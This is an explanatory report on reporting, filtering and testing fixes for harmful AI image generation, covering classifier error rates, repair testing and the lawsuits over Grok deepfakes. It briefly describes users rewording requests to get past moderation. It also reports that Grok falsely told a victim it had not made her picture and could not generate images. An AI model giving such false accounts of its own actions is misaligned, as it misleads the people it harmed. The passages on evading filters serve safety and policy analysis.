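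Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster sorting or better coordination than the existing forms. The developers consulted 49 experts and watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had found. This helped the developers remove confusing terms and add an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model, but it couldn't show whether companies would act on the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who welcome the project, point out that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage.

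### When the app, the developer and the host are different companies

So far the researcher has known whose generator she was testing, but reporters often don't. Longpre and Appel observe that companies build general-purpose models into well-known products, often without telling the public, so even listing everyone who might need a report is hard.

Suppose the researcher got the fake arrest picture from Posterly, an imaginary app for making campaign leaflets. Posterly runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained files so that others can download and run it. The app's engineers took the files from a hosting site. When she complains, Posterly, the developer and the host may each make a fair point in reply. Posterly may say that the model drew the picture. The developer may say that its licence forbids deceptive pictures and that Posterly should have enforced it.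 The host may say that it only stores files.

Companies' rules already divide responsibility in this way. Black Forest Labs' *Website and FLUX Terms of Service* (2026) provide that people who use its models under a separate agreement are governed by that agreement. Invoke, an image-making service that offered one of those models, went further. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* required the user to cover both companies' losses if somebody sued over a picture. Those terms determine who pays for a harmful picture, but they don't prevent more from being made.

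For its Copilot bounty, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, much the same advice Jones got in 2023. The advice is reasonable if the fault lies in the model. But the researcher can't tell from outside whether the fake arrest got through because of OpenAI's model or because of a filter Microsoft added. Microsoft's engineers can find out, so it would be better if they passed the report on themselves.

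Piao and colleagues similarly recommend that companies building on other people's models either accept reports and forward the relevant ones, or disclose whose models they use and point reporters to the right policy. Among model makers, 48 per cent had disclosure rules that mentioned AI, compared with 17 per cent of other AI companies, so the company offering an app is often less prepared for reports than the company that made the underlying model.

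A reporter can help work out which company is at fault. If the developer also runs the model online itself, as Black Forest Labs does, she can send it the same request 20 times. If the developer's service refuses every time and Posterly doesn't, Posterly is probably missing a filter that the developer has. If both make the picture, she should report it to both companies. She needs to check that both services use the same version of the model, or the comparison means little.

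It also helps to ask each company for something it can actually do:

- The app can add a filter to its own service, usually faster than anyone can retrain a model.
- The developer can improve the next version and warn its licensees, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
- The host can stop offering the files or attach a warning. Copies elsewhere will keep working.

For an open-weight model running on somebody's own computer, perhaps none of these will help. The report can still improve later versions, but the researcher shouldn't expect it to make the picture impossible to generate.

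Hosting sites often have a public discussion page for each model, but these pages are the wrong place to report a serious fault. In a trivial example on Hugging Face, WWHugFace opened a report titled *Ethical issue(s)* on the page of a FLUX model. Another user answered, "skill issue, I guess...", and the thread was closed the next day. Nobody there had clearly taken responsibility for answering, and if the researcher posted the prompt for a fake arrest image, anyone could copy it.

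Meta handled this more sensibly for Llama 3, an open-weight text model. Its *Use Policy* asks people to report violations, software bugs and "other problems that could lead to a violation", and gives a specific contact for problems with the model. Someone who finds a repeatable fault doesn't have to decide whether it is a bug or a violation to know where to report it. Image companies could easily adopt the same wording.

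For now, the CERT Coordination Center is the obvious place to report a fault that several companies share or blame on one another. FLARE-AI may eventually help also, but its developers list handling faults that spread through a supply chain as future work.

### What wider intake would cost

If every company accepted reports like the researcher's, somebody would have to read them, and many would be worthless. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid for nearly 600. Some of the others may have been duplicates or real faults too minor for a reward. Even so, if each report took half an hour to assess, Meta spent about 5,000 hours on them, or more than eight hours for each one it paid for.

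AI has made this worse, because anyone can now produce a plausible report in seconds. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs*, an AI-written summary of news coverage, says fake and low-quality reports overwhelmed Bugcrowd and the software projects Curl and Nextcloud, and some organisations suspended their programmes. Google had the same problem with its open-source bounty.

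Genuine reports of security flaws are multiplying too. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted around 2,500 serious software vulnerabilities published by major organisations in July, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model that spring. A security team that has to choose between investigating a fake image of an arrest and fixing a flaw that lets criminals into a hospital's network will rightly fix the flaw. This is a good reason to give image reports their own staff, but it doesn't justify sending them to a mailbox nobody monitors.

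When a tool sends one report to many companies, a bad report wastes time at each of them. If twelve organisations each spent half an hour on a careless report, they would lose six hours in total. But Zhu and colleagues estimate that a conscientious researcher could need a day or more to fill in a dozen forms by hand. Whether the tool is worthwhile depends on how many of the reports are good, and FLARE-AI has no figures on that yet.

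A company can check reports about pictures more easily than reports about software. It can use a conversation ID to confirm immediately whether its generator made the picture. A program can then send the same request 20 times and count the forbidden pictures before any person reads the report. A report of an invented fault would usually fail one of these tests. The company would have to keep its records long enough to run the first test. Some real faults would produce no forbidden pictures in 20 attempts, so a person should still review reports of severe harm that fail.

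Near-duplicate reports are harder to handle. Security researchers who advised Longpre and colleagues warned that reports differing by a few words in the prompt could flood the system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning instead of looking for exact matches. For the fake arrest, a group might contain every request for a politician in handcuffs, regardless of the wording or the politician.

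Companies could also accept more reports without paying for more. Many of the worthless reports come from people hoping for a reward, and Microsoft's content route gives them little reason to submit any. Anthropic has tried something similar for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its programme as unpaid and open to anyone, with no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. However, skilled testers may spend their time on programmes that pay, so a company might still offer rewards for reports of a few kinds of picture that it particularly wants to prevent.

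Piao and colleagues ask companies at least to run a dedicated channel for reports of harmful content, track the trends and share the data with outside researchers, but they don't ask companies to treat such content as a vulnerability. They found that only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of discrimination, toxic content and misinformation under their vulnerability policies, although these problems made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined. The incident figure is probably inflated, because the database relies heavily on news stories, and journalists are more likely to cover a fake of a politician than a leaked password.

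That would be an improvement at most of the image companies, but it wouldn't be enough for the researcher with the MP's picture. Her report contains a request that engineers can run right away, and a company that only used it to track trends would be wasting it. It would be better to count every report and give a case number to those that a quick automated test confirms. Even at a company that has never paid for a report about a picture, nine fakes in 20 attempts should be enough to get her a case number.

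## Blocking with classifiers and checking the fix

Suppose the provider accepts the researcher's report about fake pictures of an MP's arrest. Its engineers have reproduced the pictures with the same request and agree that the generator should not make them. They can change the written rule, the model's training, the filter on requests or the filter on finished pictures, or they can withdraw a feature. Their choice determines how soon the fake arrest pictures stop and how many harmless pictures are also blocked.

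### What a provider can change

Withdrawing a feature is usually the fastest fix. Within hours, the provider could stop the generator from depicting any named politician, but this would also block cartoons, campaign posters and a schoolchild's picture of Churchill. Losing those uses permanently would be a serious drawback, but it may be acceptable for a week or two while the engineers work on a narrower fix.

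Engineers can change a prompt filter almost as quickly if it is only a list of forbidden phrases. They could add "handcuffs" in minutes, but the filter would then refuse a poster for an escape artist and still miss requests that describe the arrest in other words. If the filter is a language model, as in OpenAI's Images 2.5, engineers may be able to change it by rewriting its instructions, without training a new model. They still need to test the new wording, because an instruction meant to block fake arrests could also block the cover of a crime novel.

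The output filter can catch an image of a fake arrest however the user worded the request. Engineers can make an existing filter stricter in a day, but training it to recognise a new kind of scene probably takes weeks, since people have to collect examples, label them and check the results.

Refusal training changes the image model or the chat model in front of it. It is slow, and its side effects are hard to predict because the same model handles every request. But training can also teach a model to make a harmless picture instead of the forbidden one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) attributes the difference between the product's two modes to this kind of training. In a test with requests designed to get forbidden pictures, 22.0 per cent of the pictures from the faster "instant" mode broke the rules before any filtering, compared with 6.7 per cent from the slower "thinking"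 mode.

The first step in closing a policy gap is to rewrite the published rule, which the provider can do in an afternoon, but the rule alone won't stop the generator from making a picture. If the provider responds to a report by permitting the picture, it should tell the reporter that it changed the rule, not the product.

For the fake arrest, the provider could immediately use the prompt filter to block requests for realistic pictures of politicians in police custody, train the output filter on such scenes over the following weeks, and then relax the block. This would work only if the output filter can recognise the scenes reliably.

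### How well classifiers recognise forbidden pictures

A classifier usually gives each picture a score, and the product blocks any picture that scores above a threshold the provider chooses. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), for example, describes a free moderation model that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden pictures but also blocks more harmless ones. Researchers therefore report both *recall*, the share of forbidden pictures that the classifier catches, and *precision*, the share of flagged pictures that are forbidden.

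Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, measured both on AI-generated pictures. They used a language model to turn news photograph captions into requests for sexual, violent, hateful, stereotyped and self-harm images, and sent these to five open image models with the external filters switched off. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, with at least four ratings per picture, and the researchers compared those ratings with the results of three automated moderation tools.

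On sexual content, OpenAI's moderation tool had a precision of 98.2 per cent but a recall of only 30.4 per cent. It flagged about 57 pictures, one of them wrongly, and missed nearly 130 sexual ones. Amazon's tool, Rekognition, caught about 130 of the sexual pictures but also flagged about 70 that the raters considered harmless.

OpenAI's tool was better at detecting sexual pictures than its recall suggests. Given one sexual picture and one harmless one at random, it would score the sexual one higher about 92 per cent of the time. Much of its low recall therefore came from the researchers' threshold of 0.5, and a provider could catch more by lowering it. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the results for stereotypes, because all three tools did slightly worse than chance at telling stereotyped pictures from harmless ones. OpenAI's tool had no category for stereotypes, so the researchers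 used its highest score in any category. A provider that wants to block a new kind of picture can't rely on a filter built to detect something else.

The 30.4 per cent comes from tests of a free tool for developers and is not ChatGPT's failure rate. ChatGPT's image generator uses a different safety model with a prompt filter in front of it. The researchers also counted mildly sexual pictures as unsafe, though a provider might deliberately allow them. All eight raters came from a Greek cultural background, which probably affected their ratings of stereotypes more than their ratings of nudity.

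A filter that works well with one image model may work much less well with another, which should worry anyone who repairs one. In the study, raters judged that Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev produced sexual images 66 per cent of the time when asked for them, and that AbsoluteReality, a community-made model, did so 54 per cent of the time. But in the full set of pictures, OpenAI's tool flagged only 10.4 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's output for those requests and 45.8 per cent of AbsoluteReality's. FLUX.1-dev's pictures may have been milder, which might explain some of the difference.

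A classifier's training pictures may explain some of its misses. *UnsafeBench* (2024) provides 10,000 pictures for comparing conventional classifiers with models that interpret both pictures and text. Some of the pictures come from the web and others from an AI image gallery, and people have labelled each one as safe or unsafe. The paper found that the AI-generated pictures tended to be noisier and more complex than the real ones. A classifier trained mainly on photographs may therefore misjudge generated pictures, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that this happened in their study. They also found hateful pictures with misspelt or distorted writing, which a classifier may fail to read.

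Classifiers can also make more errors for some groups than for others. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material and published its error rates, which developers in this field rarely do. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier correctly flagged about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, the classifier is more likely to miss abuse of Black children. Other developers' classifiers could be better or worse, but outsiders can't tell without published error rates.

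### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's tests of its own products give much better results. The company tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 requests designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader considered each picture made in instant mode ten times and judged 685 to be forbidden. The image filter caught 87.3 per cent of these and the prompt filter 77.2 per cent. Together they caught 96.1 per cent, so 27 would have reached the user.

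In thinking mode, the two filters together caught only 87.5 per cent of the forbidden pictures, but that mode produced far fewer of them. In both modes, less than 1 per cent of all the pictures were forbidden ones that got past the filters. An engineer who looked only at the catch rate could therefore wrongly conclude that thinking mode was less safe. Engineers can test each filter to locate a fault, but they have to test the whole product to find out whether users still get forbidden pictures.

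The grader is an AI model, which is a weakness in these figures. If it overlooks a picture that the filters also missed, nobody counts the miss. Having people grade a sample of the pictures the grader passed would show how often this happens.

In September, OpenAI reported that forbidden pictures would have reached users in 1.09 per cent of adversarial tests with one of the two Images 2.5 models and 1.41 per cent with the other, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant. In the political category, the rates were 0.35, 0.71 and 1.06 per cent, or one, two and three pictures out of about 280.

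NewsGuard's figure of 80 per cent for false claims about candidates doesn't contradict these rates, because OpenAI counted only violations of its own policies. OpenAI publishes no separate figure for likenesses. It groups fabricated or compromising depictions of real people with religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and several other things under "other", so the MP can't tell from its figures how often the filters would protect her.

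The Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards also do not report wrongful refusals. When OpenAI (2025) tested the image generator in GPT-4o, it measured both forbidden output and excessive refusal. Measuring refusal is essential because a generator that refused every request would get a perfect score for avoiding forbidden output.

Google has reported both kinds of error, but only as changes from an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* describes the text model underneath an image generator that Google released in June 2026. It reports a 21.7 per cent change in a safety test of the model's written answers about images, and a 14.41 per cent change in a test of unjustified refusals. Without the starting rates, a reader can't tell whether failures are common. The tests also don't measure the pictures that the image generator makes. Readers therefore can't use Google's and OpenAI's figures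 to compare which company's product would block more fake arrests.

### Facts that are not in the picture

Nudity is visible, so people can usually agree on whether a picture contains it. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured agreement among their raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.85 for both sexual and violent content but only about 0.6 for hate speech and stereotypes. Raters disagreed, for example, about a picture of a rally with British flags, which some people might see as hostile to a minority and others as ordinary patriotism. Classifiers are trained on judgements like these, so they can hardly be more reliable than the judgements themselves.

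An image does not show whether the person in it consented. A filter with a suitable list of faces could recognise the MP, but it could not detect that she had agreed to the researcher's test. The study has no category for likeness, though some of the suggestive pictures that got past all three moderation tools resembled real people.

Whether an election picture is deceptive depends on even more outside facts. A picture of ballots in a skip is deceptive if nobody threw ballots away, and a filter would need reliable local news to check that.

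Engineers therefore have to choose a visible feature that roughly matches the harm. They might block every realistic picture of a politician in police custody, whether or not the arrest happened. That rule would also stop a history teacher who wants a picture of Emmeline Pankhurst's arrest outside Buckingham Palace in 1914. It would miss a picture of the MP standing calmly beside a police car, which could do nearly as much damage with a misleading caption. A low error rate shows only that the filter recognises arrests, so the provider also has to ask how many of the blocked pictures would have harmed anyone.

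### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a generator receives 10 million requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, are for forbidden pictures. Its classifier blocks 95 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the legitimate requests. It therefore stops 9,500 forbidden pictures and lets 500 through. It also blocks 99,900 legitimate requests, so fewer than one in eleven of the blocked requests was for a forbidden picture.

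These figures are invented, but the scale is modest. OpenAI's users make over fifty times as many images a day.

The engineers could lower the threshold. If the classifier then caught 99 per cent of forbidden requests but wrongly blocked 3 per cent of the others, only 100 forbidden pictures would get through, but 299,700 legitimate requests would fail. The provider would refuse about 500 more legitimate requests for each additional forbidden picture it stopped. That would be well worth it to prevent a sexual image of a child, but not to prevent a picture of a councillor asleep at a meeting.

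Wrongful blocks are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because requests for political satire resemble forbidden ones more often than requests for birthday cards do. Suppose 200,000 of the day's legitimate requests are for satire, news illustrations or artistic nudes, and these account for 60,000 of the 99,900 wrongful blocks. The overall rate of wrongful blocks would still be 1 per cent, but the generator would refuse 30 per cent of these requests and about 0.4 per cent of all other legitimate requests.

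The remedy depends on who needs the picture. Cartoons like those OpenAI offers for election scenes will suit many satirists, but an editor brightening a real photograph of a riot needs the filter to allow that edit. A cartoon also won't help a painter planning a life-size nude, so the provider could permit nudity in drawings of invented adults while keeping a strict rule for photographs of real people. Engineers have to test the new boundary that each exception creates.

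Fashion has the same difficulty. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, one developer complained that the generator had begun blocking even sleepwear. Another was building a virtual fitting room that put shop clothes on pictures of its users. This is technically similar to what people did to strangers' photographs with Grok, but the customers want the edit. The thread doesn't show how many legitimate requests failed, or whether Google made the change on purpose.

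Complaints are an unreliable way to compare the two kinds of error. A developer whose sleepwear pictures are blocked knows immediately and can complain, whereas the MP may not learn about a fake arrest picture until it has spread. A provider that adjusts its filter based on complaint counts will probably make it too lenient. It should have people review random samples of both blocked and released pictures.

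A second check can reduce wrongful blocks without changing the first threshold. Suppose a slower, more accurate model reviews the 109,400 blocked requests. It releases 90 per cent of the legitimate ones and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the forbidden ones. Wrongful blocks fall from 99,900 to 9,990, while the number of forbidden pictures that get through rises from 500 to 690. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for election cartoons, but the provider could skip the second check for intimate images.

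A better classifier can ease the trade-off too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new child abuse classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI made the estimate for its own product, but it shows why a provider shouldn't assume that reducing wrongful blocks always endangers someone.

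### Testing the repair

The researcher got the fake arrest picture in 9 of 20 attempts. After the engineers change the filter, they should repeat her exact request 20 times under the same conditions. If they get no forbidden pictures, they can be confident that something has changed, because an unchanged generator would produce none in 20 attempts only about six times in a million.

They also need to know how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably possible. After 60 attempts with no failures, the rate could still be about 5 per cent, which a persistent user could exploit.

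Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives an approximate upper limit on how often the fault occurs. The engineers would need about 300 clean attempts to bring that limit down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. A company can automate this. OpenAI says one of its Images 2.6 models can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, so 3,000 attempts could take about five hours even if the engineers ran them one after another. They should repeat some at full quality in case the filter behaves differently.

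Sixty clean attempts with one sentence show only that the sentence no longer works. A thorough check would cover several kinds of request.

| What to test | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original request, word for word | The repair failed or has not reached that version. |
| The same scene in other words, and with other politicians | The engineers blocked a phrase or a name instead of the scene. |
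| Other modes, apps and access routes | Only part of the product has the repair. |
| Other languages | The filter learned mainly from one language. |
| People of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups | The filter protects some people less well. |
| Legitimate requests, such as a cartoon of the MP or an actor in handcuffs | The repair blocks too much. |

The engineers should judge each group separately. If they make ten attempts in each of six languages and see no failures, they have 60 clean results overall, but the failure rate in any one language could still be about 26 per cent. Google lists multilingual safety separately in its figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for much the same reason.

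Moderation can be stricter or looser through a provider's programming interface than in its app. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that requests which succeeded in ChatGPT failed through the programming interface, even on its "low" moderation setting. The error message in the thread includes the stage at which the picture was blocked ("output"), the category ("sexual"), and a request ID to quote when disputing the decision. Those details would let an engineer find the responsible filter quickly. They could also help someone evade it, so a provider may prefer to give ordinary users only the ID.

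The engineers should run the same set of legitimate requests before and after the repair. OpenAI compared Images 2.5 with its predecessor this way, using the exact McNemar test, which ignores requests whose result stayed the same and checks whether the others changed mostly in one direction. If a repair blocks five requests that used to work and unblocks none, chance could still plausibly explain the result; it would take six to meet the usual 5 per cent standard. Because an image generator's results can vary for the same request, it would be fairer to run each request several times and compare how often it is blocked before and after the repair.

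The test also shows that OpenAI's apparent progress on political pictures is very uncertain. One model released one forbidden picture, where Images 2.0 had released three. Even if only two requests changed and both improved, chance alone would move both in the same direction half the time, just as two tossed coins land the same way half the time.

Someone other than the engineers should write part of the test set and keep it from them until the fix is ready. Otherwise the engineers may unintentionally build a filter that blocks little beyond the test requests. The researcher can help by sending related requests that were not in her report.

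### When to close the case, and when to reopen it

The provider should set the standard for closing the case before anyone sees the test results. For the fake arrest, it might require no forbidden pictures in 300 attempts across different wordings, enough attempts in each mode and major language to judge them separately, and no clear rise in wrongful refusals. For intimate images, a stricter limit on forbidden pictures and a looser one on wrongful refusals would make sense.

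When the repair meets the standard, the provider should tell the researcher which versions have it and let her repeat her 20 attempts without risking her account. Her test is too small to confirm a very low failure rate, but it could show that her region or type of account still has the old filter. The provider should also tell her and the MP the size of its own test, because "no failures in 300 attempts" is more informative than "fixed".

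Some repairs won't meet the standard. If a filter still releases the fake arrest one time in fifty and stricter settings would block political cartoons, the provider may reasonably accept the remaining risk. It should record that decision, with the failure rate and the reason, instead of marking the fault as repaired. If only a temporary block keeps the pictures from users, the case should stay open.

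A closed case needs retesting whenever the image model, the filters or their instructions change. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 on 4 November, so a fix made in the summer had to keep working through two model releases before the end of the year. The results for FLUX.1-dev and AbsoluteReality suggest that an unchanged filter may catch a very different share of a new model's pictures.

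A new version can also be better overall but worse in one category. In OpenAI's tests of requests related to wrongdoing, Images 2.0 released about six forbidden pictures out of 245, while the two Images 2.5 models released about seven and eight. The increases are small enough to be chance, but they would justify rerunning old cases in that category. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* reports that a BBC investigation still found failures in ChatGPT's image generator after OpenAI added safeguards.

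The provider can keep the researcher's requests, as Cattell and colleagues propose, and run them automatically before each release. Such a test might have caught the change in Meta AI, which refused to make a fake executive order in April but produced it by October. If the fake arrest returns, the provider should reopen the old case under the same number, so engineers can see what they tried before and the researcher doesn't have to prove the fault again.

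## When the law treats the generator as defective

When a provider gives the MP's researcher a case number, it also creates a dated record that it knew its generator made fake arrest pictures. Its engineers can use that record to fix the fault. If they don't, somebody harmed by a later picture may use the record in court.

### Unlawful content and defective products

The law usually treats a harmful picture as unlawful content, so a court asks whether the person who made or posted it broke the law, and whether the site hosting it met its duties, such as removing an intimate image on time. Product liability law concerns the tool that made the picture. If a ladder collapses under a painter, the painter can sue the manufacturer without showing that it meant harm.

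In American law, a product has a *design defect* if it is unreasonably dangerous even when it works as its maker planned. The injured person often has to show that a safer design was practical. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from the maker's plan. *Failure to warn* means the maker knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell people about it.

A court doesn't have to accept a provider's rules as the standard of safety, so a policy gap could be a design defect in law even though an engineer would close the report as "by design". But a court also requires that someone was injured. The researcher never posted the nine fake arrest images, so the MP has little to sue over, though the images would still interest an engineer.

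Warnings are poorly suited to preventing fake pictures. A man who wants to make a fake nude of a stranger already knows that a generator can do it. A useful warning would have to reach the stranger, who could then decide not to post her photograph.

### The claims about Grok

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design, a manufacturing defect, a marketing defect and negligence among her claims. The Verge reported that she called the product "unreasonably dangerous as designed".

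A woman in South Carolina brought a proposed class action in California eight days later. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), by her lawyers at Berger Montague, gives her account. She posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She reported the picture several times a day, and X removed it on the third day. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it hadn't made the picture and couldn't generate images.

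Her lawyers allege that Grok's design was defective because it had no safeguard to ensure that people in sexualised pictures had consented, published the pictures itself, and couldn't delete its own posts when the person shown asked. To show that a safer design was practical, they point to measures they say other companies use, including filtered training data, outside testing before release, and filters on prompts and finished pictures. They also quote Grok's published system prompt, under which the model had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless instructed otherwise.

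The lawyers plead a manufacturing defect as an alternative. The design claim seems to fit better, because everyone who used Grok on X got much the same software, and nobody received a faulty copy. The design claim also doesn't depend on whether xAI intended the result. Musk promised in January to fix any "bug", while Virginia's attorney general now argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

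Virginia and Oregon both sued on 23 November under consumer protection law. Both states accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Oregon also alleges that the companies failed to disclose "known, significant defects" and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice. The disclosure allegation is close to a failure-to-warn claim, and it covers people who posted photographs on X believing they were safe there. Baltimore had already sued under its own consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, 2026).

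These are all allegations, and none of the rulings reported so far decides whether Grok was defective.

### What xAI says in reply

xAI, now called SpaceXSI, mainly blames users. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes its response to the two states, that people who misused Grok Imagine were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may be true of some of them. It doesn't describe the public replies on X in January, where AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough.

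The company made the same argument in July when it sued Terry Harwood, a man accused of making child abuse images with Grok. xAI says Grok refused his requests and he kept changing them to get past its moderation (The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*). It also wants him to pay for the lawsuits his victims bring against it, under a clause in its terms of service (Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*). If courts enforce the clause, the user would be legally liable for those costs, but few users could pay a large judgment.

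The Labour MP Jess Asato is suing in London over sexualised images of her, using privacy and data protection law. She wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" that stop Grok from making manipulated images of her, in effect a court-ordered repair. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports the company's defence that it removed the images that broke its terms, that reasonable people would see the others as fictitious, and that it did not determine what users typed. Asato replies that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add its own graphic details.

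Asato's point would also matter in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A company loses that protection for material it helped to create. Ari Waldman, a law professor, told Axios (*Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities*, 2026) that X would be immune if a third party had made the images, but that immunity "does not automatically apply" to pictures from its own AI tool. St. Clair argues that whatever Grok generates and publishes is xAI's own creation.

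The counterargument is that the user supplied both the photograph and the idea, so Grok acted as a photo editor. That argument is weak for a tool that draws a body nobody has photographed, and weaker if the tool embellishes the request. The question is still open, though a case brought by three Tennessee teenagers might help settle it (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230*). A judge has rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides a Minnesota law on election deepfakes (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*), but that law punishes people who share fakes, so the ruling is little guide to how courts will treat a company that makes them.

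### What the judges have decided

Most of the rulings so far concern where the cases should be heard. X's terms send disputes to Texas. A New York judge ordered St. Clair's case moved there and in July refused to delay the move while St. Clair appealed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)). In late September, a California judge declined to pause the class action or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

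By July, the California case had four plaintiffs. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* reports xAI's argument that three of them had accepted its terms by clicking "Got it" on an update notice and continuing to use X. The fourth is not alleged to be an X user. Terms of service are a weak defense against claims from people who never signed up, including many of those shown in fake images.

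The closest ruling on substance concerned a text chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a family whose teenage son had died by suicide pursue claims that Character.AI's chatbot was a defective product. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025) adds that the judge declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which limited a free speech defence. The ruling only let the case continue, and it involved a death, whereas the South Carolina woman claims emotional distress, damage to her reputation and about five hours of unpaid leave. American product liability law developed around physical injury, which may be a bigger obstacle for her than Section 230.

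### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly counts software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. It is due to apply, through national laws, to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Generators already on the market stay under the older rules, but providers replace their models so often that this may not matter for long.

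The directive compensates people for death, personal injury, damaged property and lost private data. Injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A woman who develops depression after a fake nude of her spreads could therefore claim compensation, including for lost wages, even if she never used the generator herself. However, the directive does not list damage to reputation, and its preamble says that an invasion of privacy does not by itself create liability under the directive. Shame and panic without a diagnosis would probably not be enough. Helen Marsh could not use the directive to claim for a lost election and would have to rely on defamation or another national law.

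A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A maker can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if it still controls the software and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An online generator stays under its provider's control, so a known safeguard failure that the provider doesn't fix could well qualify. Under the directive, a third party's part in causing the damage also does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim, which makes blaming the user a much weaker defence.

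The provider's best reply probably concerns foreseeable use. The preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration. Digitally undressing a stranger is deliberate abuse, so a provider could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a product to withstand it. The victim would answer that the provider knew about this abuse and had promised to block it. Her argument seems the better one if a single plain sentence produced the picture, but much weaker if the user had to reword the request sixty times.

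### Whether anyone has to report the failure

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act seems relevant. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, which might cover the mass use of image generators to undress women in photos.

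But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary image generator isn't one. The Act's list includes systems for sorting job applicants and assessing credit. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so Posterly, the imaginary app for campaign leaflets, might qualify. Lawmakers have also postponed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

Article 55 separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This requirement could apply to a large chat model that also draws pictures, but probably not to a smaller model that only makes images.

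In the United States, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. xAI claims it made 73,604 such reports in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). These reports cover users and files, and services need not identify which safeguard failed to block an image. The reports may also be incomplete. A class action alleges that xAI sent the centre a single report about a man who had made thousands of abuse images, and attached only the innocent original photograph, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*.

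### Bans on undressing tools

Minnesota went further than requiring reports. Its legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban apps and websites that let people make such images (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). According to TechSpot, the penalty is $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. xAI calculated that 100,000 images would cost a company $50 billion.

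xAI sued on free speech grounds. It argued that the law might cover a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers, and Fortune (2026) reported its objection that the definition of "intimate part" takes in body parts people routinely show in public. That is a fair worry about satire and beach photographs. But a definition limited to full nudity would miss the bikini edits that many of the women on X complained about.

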